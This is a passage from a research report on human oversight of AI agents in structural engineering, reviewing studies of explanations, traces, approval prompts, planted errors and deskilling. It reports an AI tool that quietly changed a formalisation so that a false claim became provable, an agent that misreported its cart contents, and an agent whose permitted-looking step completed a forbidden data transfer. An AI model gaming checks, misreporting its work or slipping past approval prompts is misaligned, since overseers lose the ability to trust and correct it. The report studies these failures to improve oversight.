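People still have to decide whether the property is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how this goes wrong when an AI system writes the description of the program, the property and the proof. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude's description passed every check but essentially reproduced the textbook algorithm on which Etcd is based. In another case, an AI tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool quietly restricted x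 to whole numbers. No whole number gives 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

AI reviewers don't reliably catch faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that language models had written. Their employer sells verification, so it benefits if clients believe that specifications need experts, but others also report that specifications are hard to get right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* identifies writing definitions and theorem statements that people could audit as the main human bottleneck.

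Proofs can also leave out a part that everything else depends on. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the firm Cryspen over a formally verified encryption library that gave wrong results because of a bug in an internal component. A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote on Cryspen's site that the firm had begun revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. An engineering firm faces the same problem if it proves that its design software applies the building code correctly. The proof wouldn't cover errors in the soil report or in the code itself, which was wrong at Sleipner.

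### Open review and its costs

Publishing a design, method or log lets outsiders question assumptions that everyone on the project shares. In 1978 a question from an engineering student led William LeMessurier, by his own account, to recheck the frame of the new Citicorp Center in New York. He found that diagonal winds strained it more than he had allowed for, and that the builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld. Neither his firm nor the city had found the problem in their checks.

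Firms can also learn what to look for from errors that others publish. If one company reports that its agent clamped a beam's ends by mistake, many others could avoid the same error. Openness can also strengthen public trust, but only if someone competent reviews what is published. Malicious or careless readers can do harm with what they find.

Volunteers are already scarce in software, where openness is common. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, and the projects had made 97 fixes. If the same share of the other 21,119 were real, about 19,000 flaws were still unchecked, though the reviewers may have started with the most convincing. AI has made it easy to find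 possible errors in public work, but people still have to judge and repair them, and probably few would volunteer to do so for a two-storey clinic.

Clients also have good reasons to refuse. The clinic's drawings could show a burglar where it stores its drugs, and the plans of a waterworks could help someone attack it. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), warns that pooling data from many projects raises the risk from hackers. Firms also want to protect methods that give them an advantage. Yu and colleagues are applying for patents on their work, but they have published the code that directs the agent and plan to release their simulation data. That lets outsiders examine the method without a client releasing a building's plans. A design firm could similarly publish its agent's screening criteria and its results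 on standard test structures.

Delaying publication reduces some of the danger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when outside firms confirm a flaw, the company privately tells the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Buildings take longer to repair. Welders strengthened the Citicorp Center at night over several months, and the public didn't learn of the danger until 1995. Secrecy during the repair is easier to defend than the seventeen years of silence, during which other engineers couldn't learn from the mistake.

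### Confidential reporting

CROSS makes errors public without publishing the whole project. An engineer reports a safety concern or near miss in confidence. Experts review the report, and the scheme publishes it without identifying the people involved, according to IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety*. Two British engineering institutions set CROSS up in 2005, basing its method on a scheme that NASA developed for American aviation. According to ICE's *CROSS-UK*, the Building Safety Regulator has made CROSS the official voluntary reporting system until at least 2028, but CROSS remains independent of the regulator.

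Engineers who leave a doubt out of their own records for fear of a lawsuit can still report it to CROSS, which publishes reports without naming the firm or the client. A published report also reaches more people than a firm's internal file would.

Confidential reports can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A rise in reports may mean more errors or more willingness to report them. In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, Lawrence (2023) interprets confidential reports and legal claims together as a sign that design errors are increasing. If he is right, the increase began before AI agents came into use, so later studies can't simply attribute it to them.

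CROSS doesn't appear to have published a report about an AI tool yet. The nearest are its warnings about wrong steel-section data and outdated design software. Structural engineers have considered the subject, and Jones (2025), in *Roundtable*, summarises the institution's June 2025 discussion of AI's risks and possible safety benefits. The lack of AI reports may mean that few serious errors have occurred, or that engineers caught them and thought them too routine to report. It may also mean that the people who found errors didn't know an AI system had made them, since a contractor who notices an undersized beam on site sees only the drawing and the engineer's seal.

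## Tests of measures meant to keep human judgement effective

Firms, regulators and software makers have proposed many ways to help reviewers catch errors in AI output, such as showing the AI's reasoning, asking reviewers for their own estimate before they see the AI's answer, or planting errors to see who notices. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents around the needs of the people who oversee them. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly on programmers, students and volunteers in sessions of an hour or less.

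A test can show that a measure helps only if some of the AI's outputs are wrong and the researchers count how often people accept wrong outputs separately from how often they accept right ones. If most outputs are right, an overall accuracy score will be high even for reviewers who approve everything and catch no errors. Counting only the errors caught would favour reviewers who reject everything, including correct work. Reviewers' confidence can't replace either count, because it often rises when their accuracy doesn't.

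### Explaining the AI's answer

An explanation gives the reviewing engineer something to check. If an agent writes that it modelled the clinic's beam as free to rotate at its ends, the engineer can compare that with the drawing. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more believable.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. For example, one function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. A language model wrote a plausible but wrong assertion for it, which would have rejected a correct result whenever a shared number appeared twice in the first list.

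The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions in plain English did not improve judgements overall. Some comments left out a condition, added one or misstated one. These cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 40% compared with accurate comments, yet people who saw them were more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99).

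In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud, and they often checked the assertion clause by clause against the documentation. That method works poorly when every clause looks familiar but one is subtly wrong. An engineer who checks an agent's calculation item by item against the building code could miss a wrong support condition in the same way.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't check the answer for themselves. They gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each and earned a bonus for every right judgement. The paper's accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

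| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. This slightly understates the value of the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with the trace and with arguments for and against. But for an engineer who seals drawings, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rechecking a right one. People accepted wrong answers least often when given arguments for and against, with the rate falling from 53% to 47%. Each group judged only about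 a hundred wrong answers, so that drop could easily be chance.

Most engineers can recalculate a beam, but these participants couldn't, so the results apply better to an engineer who reviews work outside their field or has lost the skill to judge it. Asking an agent for the strongest case against its own design would take little effort and might bring up something the engineer hadn't thought to ask about, such as vibration.

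Studies that measure only trust can't show whether explanations help. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that fuller explanations increased trust in a test with 34 participants. The group with the fullest explanations also rejected more of the AI's recommendations, but the experiment wasn't designed to show whether those rejections were correct. Trust may even be a sign of weaker scrutiny, since *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that people who agreed with a model's verdict and trusted it were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

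### Showing what the agent did

Many agents display a trace of their work, including the plan, each action, screenshots and summaries. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser on the person's behalf. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

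For the last study, the researchers built a new display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the relevant step, and put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent seemed to have met. Each participant judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

Average accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The whole gain came from the correct results, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. With the new display, they found errors faster (in about 230 seconds instead of 271), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was right (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that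 the ticks contributed to this higher confidence, since requirements that the agent had wrongly assessed as met also got a tick.

Displays for coding agents have done better. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of such agents answered questions about ten real traces. They understood what had happened and located errors more accurately and quickly with a visual version of the trace than with the agent program's own log. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that specialised, structured explanations of failed runs outperformed those from a general-purpose model. Both results are encouraging for diagnosis, but someone tracing a known failure has an easier job than the clinic's engineer, who has a table of passing beams and no sign that anything is wrong.

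### Putting the evidence in the approval prompt

An approval prompt usually shows only the agent's next step, which can look harmless even if the steps before it make it forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

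The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers each approve or refuse 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. They compared four prompts, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
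| The same facts, with the relevant log entries linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Of the measures tested on agents, this one has the clearest effect on detection. Volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests with the short description and 76% with the linked log. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Organising it added about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Organising the log also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these whether or not the log was organised. A wrong load carried from an old brief through several calculations into a beam's design would be an error of this kind.

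The better prompts take more time and cause more false alarms, and both drawbacks matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in a hundred is unsafe and people behave as these volunteers did, then in every thousand requests they would let through five or six unsafe ones and refuse about 80 harmless ones with the short description, taking roughly four and a half hours. With the linked log, they would let through two or three unsafe ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones, taking roughly nine hours. The extra time and false alarms are justified for a drawing about to go to the steel fabricator, but not for every change to a draft.

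Approval prompts also have no effect when users have switched them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A firm may therefore benefit more from choosing the few actions that need approval than from improving every prompt. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies that is consistent with this. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them.

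### Making people answerable for their decisions

The case for an engineer's signature depends on people checking a decision more carefully when they must answer for it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who didn't.

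In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar experiment with professional airline pilots in a simulator. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable, however, made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

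The difference may be because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Engineers have likewise known since they first used a seal that they are responsible for the work they approve, so a licensing board's reminder that this includes AI output might also add little. What engineers are accountable for probably matters too, since an engineer whose manager asks only whether the drawings went out on time has a motive to approve them quickly.

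A later experiment on choosing job applicants also gives little evidence that holding people accountable helps. *Check the box!* (2023) compares people told that they were responsible for the decision, people told that the AI system made errors, and a control group, with about 30 in each. On one layer of detailed applicant data, the control group spent an average of 48 seconds, the responsible group 55 and the group warned about errors 74. But on another layer, the warned group spent only about half as long as the control group, so the warning may have redirected people's checking more than it increased it. These times measure only effort, and people can look at a page for a long time without noticing its errors.

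Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation. Making errors easier to correct may be more effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A firm discourages its engineers from rejecting a beam if they can approve it with one click but must write a report and rerun the model to reject it.

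### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Engineers who write down their own estimate, say "a few centimetres", before they open the agent's table can't anchor on its figure of 2.6 millimetres. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea from medicine into research on AI advice. The study's 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it.

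Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit. If a firm lets its engineers vote on their software, they could easily reject the design that best protects them from following wrong advice.

Later evidence on this depends partly on how researchers define good use of advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which some people predicted a risk before seeing the AI's recommendation and then revised their prediction, while others saw the recommendation from the start. In the reanalysis, the people who predicted first came closer to the right level of reliance on the AI, whereas the original researchers had drawn a different conclusion.

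Neither experiment involved an agent or an engineering design. An estimate for a single beam takes about a minute, but nobody can estimate every figure in a 400-page calculation package. The engineer would have to choose a few that govern the design, such as the total load on the foundations and the sag of the longest beam. The method also depends on the skill it is supposed to protect, because an engineer with no sense of scale might guess "a few millimetres".

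### Approving a plan before the agent acts

A plan is shorter than the finished work, and correcting a mistake in the plan keeps it out of everything that follows. A mistaken line such as "model all beams with clamped ends" would be worth correcting before the agent sizes two hundred beams.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its errors. Each of the 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order, and carried it over into the draft. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

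The paper recommends the questions about assumptions, but its results don't strongly support them. The group that answered them accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group that considered changes to a step, but not significantly fewer than the group that got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result changed direction, and the odds of accurate feedback were less than half those without any questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Until someone resolves this contradiction, it is safest to assume that the questions have no demonstrated benefit.

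Participants still felt that the questions helped. In separate interviews with 12 people, nobody chose the version without questions as the best support for critical thinking. The interviews also suggest that, in practice, people may skip the plan. Five of the 12 went straight to the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it.

Letting people edit the plan may not be enough either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users corrected an agent's step-by-step plan for everyday jobs such as planning a trip, then followed the agent as it carried out the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. Even with a better model, though, the agent's input file may not match the plan the engineer approved.

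### Planting known errors

Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and shows screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. An engineering firm could do the same by putting known errors into some of the calculations its reviewers receive. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people override deliberately flawed AI suggestions, but reports no test of the idea.

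Planted errors would solve a problem that dip samples leave open, because they show whether a falling error count means better AI or worse reviewers. If a firm plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find 7 real errors in the same work, the firm can estimate the total number of real errors:

7 ÷ 0.70 = 10

That would leave about three undiscovered. Software engineers have used this calculation, known as error seeding, since the 1970s. The estimate is rough with only 20 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so between one and eight real errors could remain in the work. Detecting a decline takes more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing that reviewers' detection rate had fallen from 70% to 50%, a firm would need to plant about 90 errors before the change and 90 after it.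 A large firm could plant that many across all its reviewers, but not for each one.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A firm that plants misaligned dimensions will not learn how well its reviewers detect beam ends wrongly modelled as clamped.

Planting errors might improve vigilance as well as measure it. In 2007, researchers who had found that people miss more targets when targets are rare reported that short bursts of practice, with many targets and immediate feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The participants were volunteers searching images, which is a different task from reviewing a calculation. For an engineering firm, the main risk is that someone forgets to remove a planted error before the drawings go out, so somebody other than the reviewer has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure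 every one is removed.

### Withholding tools from beginners

The measures described so far apply while a person reviews something, and most of them need a reviewer who already has the skill to judge it. Other proposals try to build or preserve that skill over years.

IStructE warns that firms may deskill younger engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do. It advises firms to give beginners access to such tools only once they have shown that they can follow the design process on their own, so that they learn a skill before handing it to AI. IStructE cites no test of this measure and doesn't specify who should judge beginners' competence or how.

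The indirect evidence is mixed. Yao's summary of the patent lawyers' trial fits the advice, because seniors benefited from AI while juniors split into those who learned faster and those who seemed to stop learning. But a ban would have held back the juniors who learned faster. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the assistant for explanations learned about as much as people without it. That suggests limiting what beginners use the tool for rather than banning it. A firm could let graduates ask about concepts from the first day but have them size beams themselves until they can explain the support conditions to a senior colleague. It could then do the same for frames and foundations.

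A policy of delaying graduates' access to AI could also fail because managers have to enforce it. A manager with a deadline next week has to accept slower work now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. A large firm could evaluate the policy by giving half of each year's graduates access immediately and the other half after six months, then testing both groups without AI at the end of their second year.

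### Regular unaided practice

Practice should help preserve skills that decay without use, and research on pilots provides some evidence for this. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots who had flown by hand more recently handled a simulated aircraft better. The US aviation regulator has since encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. But Ebbatson's study found a correlation, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. The study also measured how well pilots handled the controls, whereas Casner and colleagues found that pilots' weakest skills were mental ones.

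An engineering firm could try this by having each engineer do one 20-minute hand calculation a week, which would take about 15 hours a year, or less than 1% of their working time. It would be best to choose a calculation that the agent has already done, so that the practice also serves as an independent check. It is not known how much practice an engineer needs to keep a sense of scale, or whether 20 minutes a week is close to enough.

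### Tutors that refuse to give full solutions

If beginners learn less because an assistant does the work for them, one that gives hints instead of answers may help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in the trial with about a thousand high-school students. One group used the ordinary assistant, which left them worse off in the later exam, and another used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers. Practice scores rose by 127% with the hint version and 48% with the ordinary one. In the exam, the hint group did about as well as the students without AI, so the restriction removed most of the harm but didn't improve on ordinary practice.

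In a smaller trial, withholding complete solutions wasn't enough. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, compares three ways of learning competitive programming with the same underlying model. One group used an ordinary assistant that would write the code. Another used the model as a teacher that withheld complete solutions. The third used the team's own system, AI Cosmos, which also withheld them but let students write, run and debug their programs in the same workspace as the AI. After two training sessions and a week's gap, everyone worked on two new problems.

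| Group | People | Average score out of 100 | Problems mastered out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Teacher that withheld solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| AI Cosmos | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |

The differences in scores could be due to chance. "Mastered" means that experts who didn't know which group a student was in judged the program to be a substantially complete and correct version of the intended method. On that measure, AI Cosmos did significantly better than the teacher version, but not significantly better than the ordinary assistant.

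The teacher version had the lowest average on both measures, so refusing to give answers may achieve little unless students have something useful to do instead. Running their own faulty programs may have been what taught them. A structural engineering tutor could similarly refuse to size a beam but let the graduate clamp its ends in a model and watch the sag fall from 65 millimetres to 13.

This evidence is limited because the team analysed only the 54 of 140 recruited students who completed the whole programme, the people who built the system ran the trial, and no group learned without AI. In a companion trial, 111 students prepared for a law exam, and those who used AI Cosmos initially gained more than those who used the ordinary assistant. When the team retested 54 of these students about four weeks later, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

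### Testing people without the tool

A firm that tests its engineers without AI can find out which of them can still judge AI's output. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in a 13-week postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney, with 87 students in 17 teams. Students could let AI produce most of their software but had to make the decisions themselves. They defined each task, delegated it, inspected and verified the result, and reviewed one another's changes before adding the work to the shared project.

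The university then collected several kinds of evidence about what each student understood. Students declared their use of AI with each code change, reported progress at weekly meetings and wrote reflections on their own contribution. They also sat a supervised exam without AI. The exam was worth 30% of the course mark, and students had to earn at least 30% of the exam marks to pass the course.

The oral test was weaker than planned. Every student was supposed to be able to answer questions about any part of the team's system, but each team had only two minutes of questions after its demonstration. In teams of about five, usually one student answered, and occasionally two. Shakiba proposes seven minutes next time, which would still be too short to question everyone in depth. Questioning each of the 87 students alone for ten minutes would have taken 14.5 hours. A firm with 40 engineers could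 question each of them for ten minutes once a year in under seven hours.

Shakiba also found that AI had made some of the marking criteria much less informative, because most teams could now produce tidy, working software. Teams still differed in how well they combined components, diagnosed failures and justified trade-offs. Written evidence was also less informative, since a student could use AI for the code, the reflection and the prepared explanation. The course had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the workflow or the tests made anyone more competent.

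A test that allows AI can still reveal what a person doesn't understand. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) describes a 30-minute exam in which electrical engineering students had to find the faults in a real circuit and demonstrate a repair. They could consult a chatbot if they handed over the conversation afterwards. The chatbots often made sensible suggestions, but the students still had to take the measurements, and the conversations exposed gaps in the students' grasp of basic concepts. An equivalent test for structural engineers would give them a drawing, a finished computer model with one wrong support condition, and half an hour to find the error.

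American engineers take supervised exams without AI to get a licence, but only at the start of their careers. Many states then require continuing education, but none of it has to include a test of unaided calculation. Airline pilots in Europe have to pass a simulator check every six months. A similar check for engineers would reveal any decline in their skills, but would prevent it only if engineers practised for the test or firms acted on the results.

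### The tests side by side

| Measure | What researchers tested | On whom | Result | Practising engineers, or longer than a few weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Comments on AI-written assertions (Kaufman and colleagues); four kinds of explanation, compared with none (Palod and colleagues) | 86 programmers; 125 high-school graduates | No overall gain from comments, and poor ones raised confidence; arguments for and against may help | Programmers of varied experience; single sessions |
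| Agent traces | A new display with requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology company employees | As many wrong results missed as before, with more confidence | No; one session |
| Fuller approval prompts | Four prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 80 volunteers | Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%; decisions took twice as long | No; about 20 minutes |
| Accountability | Telling people that they would have to justify their decisions | Students; airline pilots | Less automation bias in students; no significant effect on pilots | Pilots, but no engineers; single sessions |
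| Own judgement first | Deciding before seeing the advice, asking for it or waiting for it (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 people | Less acceptance of wrong advice; people disliked it | No; one session |
| Plan approval | Questions about plans with planted errors (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 people | No reliable gain over no questions | No; about an hour |
| Planted errors | Bursts of practice with frequent targets, in image search only | Volunteers | Better detection of rare targets; **untested here for engineering review** | No |
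| Staged access | **Untested**: IStructE gives advice without a trial | Nobody | Unknown | No |
| Regular unaided practice | Correlation between recent hand flying and skill; **no trial here** | Airline pilots | Recent practice went with better handling | Pilots, but no engineers |
| Tutors that withhold solutions | Hints instead of answers; a teacher version and a shared workspace (*AI Cosmos*) | About 1,000 high-school students; 54 programming students | Hints removed most of the harm; withholding alone gave the lowest scores in the smaller trial | No; the programming test came a week after training |
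| Competence tests | Supervised exam and oral questions, without a comparison group (Shakiba) | 87 engineering students | Effect on competence unknown | Students; 13-week course |

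## Equity among engineers and the public they serve

A firm of five hundred engineers can spare people for unaided practice or a second review more easily than an engineer who works alone. Outside the profession, people who rely on old pipes and bridges may never learn that an AI tool helped decide whose repairs came first. Equity means fairness in how the benefits, burdens and risks of AI tools fall on all these people. The word covers three separate questions:

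| Question | What would be fair | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets good tools and training? | Engineers of similar ability can get tools that suit their projects, and can learn to check them, whatever their rank, employer or country | A district has no engineer to check an agent's design. Should it build a clinic that only an agent has designed, or one that nobody qualified has designed? |
| Who bears the cost of the safeguards? | Each firm's costs are in proportion to the risk its work creates | A sole practitioner must keep the same register as a firm of 100. An exemption would help the practitioner but leave their clients with less protection |
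| Whose safety or services suffer when a tool is biased? | People who face the same danger get the same protection, wherever they live | A city can dig up suspected lead pipes evenly across its districts, or start where lead is most likely |

A measure can improve equity among engineers and worsen it for the public they serve. If a supplier gave away an AI agent trained mainly on American buildings, engineers in Malawi would gain a tool, but their clients might get designs that suit American soil, steel and weather.

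### Small firms and poorer regions

AI agents could let small teams take on work that used to need a consortium. The AI-designed wind foundation suggests this is possible, although its team could draw on the experience of the comparison platform's chief scientist. A small firm that rents an agent by the month doesn't get that experience with it.

The same price is also a much bigger expense in some places than in others. Suppose an agent costs $100 a month. That is about 1% of the pay of an American engineer who earns $8,000 a month, and 20% for an engineer elsewhere who earns $500. The second engineer could download a free model, but would need a powerful computer to run a good one. Engineering X, an international safety programme that Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering helped to found, points out in *Harnessing AI for a safer world* that some regions lack widespread access to data centres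 and high-performance computers.

AI tools can cost more to use in some languages than in others. Suppliers usually charge software developers by the fragment of text, and in 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many fragments in one language as in another. Suppliers have since narrowed the gap for some languages. According to a working group's notes in the Engineering Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025), AI also helps people who work in a second language to write more naturally, and people with dyslexia to write well-organised documents.

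Local building codes are a harder problem. Engineers in several African countries still design concrete to BS 8110, a standard that Britain withdrew in 2010 in favour of a European one. Suppose a concrete beam carries 5 kilonewtons per metre of permanent load and 7 of people and furniture. BS 8110 multiplies these by safety factors of 1.4 and 1.6, which gives 18.2 kilonewtons per metre. The European standard's usual factors of 1.35 and 1.5 give 17.25, about 5% less. Each standard also has its own rules for calculating strength. An AI agent that took the loads from one and the strengths from the other could produce a beam that neither standard allows.

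An engineer who knows the local standard could catch this. Agents therefore probably help most where capable engineers lack staff and software, and least where there is no engineer. Even there, an agent's design may be better than what a builder would otherwise build, but someone still has to confirm that the soil and materials match the design's assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well agents apply the building codes of poorer countries.

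Access is uneven within rich countries too. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) draws on surveys of more than 30,000 American employees across occupations. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, and use increased with rank. Junior engineers may be missing useful practice with AI, or they may be getting more of the unaided practice that builds their judgement.

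### Entry-level jobs

Graduates can't learn to judge AI output at work if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

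Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't limited to programmers. But the researchers don't claim AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

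Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason for caution. Using public data from employers, they compared the change in young people's employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. They found a relative fall of about 16% by the end of 2025. The same method gave falls of 15% to 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In those recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, and they don't clearly seem to have done so this time.

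Unemployment figures look less alarming than the payroll data. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports a study by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, who found that 7.3% of recent American graduates were unemployed in summer 2026. The rate was 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. These figures are consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but found work in a shop counts as employed.

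Studies of individual firms also conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study in which American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and a Danish study that found no such decline. In a third, firms that adopted GitHub Copilot tended to hire more entry-level software engineers. The market looks worse in South Korea. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026), information technology job postings there fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of postings were for entry-level positions.

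The evidence suggests that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, including software jobs, but does not establish how much of this is due to AI. None of these figures covers graduate structural or mechanical engineers separately. The cause matters less for oversight, because a firm that hires few juniors now will have few experienced reviewers in fifteen years, whether it cut hiring because of AI or interest rates.

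### Whether to keep AI from graduates

IStructE advises giving beginners AI tools only after they have shown they can follow the design process. This may protect their skills but hurt their careers. According to a figure cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 35% of American entry-level job postings required AI skills in 2026. The paper also reports that people with ten or more years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, the largest group. A graduate whose first employer withheld AI for a year would have to compete with these experienced applicants.

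Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, describe a computer science graduate who sent out hundreds of applications without success. A civil engineering firm then hired him because it wanted an AI "evangelist", and a year later he left for an AI start-up. One case proves little, but it shows that some employers reward the ability to introduce AI tools, which is a different skill from judging whether a beam is safe.

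The dilemma is worst for graduates on short contracts, who may have to look for another job before the restriction ends. A firm could reduce the harm by letting graduates use agents on finished projects from the start. For example, they could size the beams for a live project by hand, and run an agent on a clinic the firm designed last year to look for the agent's mistakes. That would give them AI experience to show an employer without letting the agent do the work they need to learn from. Neither this approach nor staged access has been tested, and neither helps graduates who don't yet have a job.

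### Registers and reviews in a firm of one

The surveyors' rules on registers, written decisions and quarterly risk reviews apply to sole practitioners as well as large firms. Nobody seems to have measured what they cost, but a rough estimate shows where the burden falls. Suppose a surveyor who works alone uses three AI tools and spends this much time on the rules each year:

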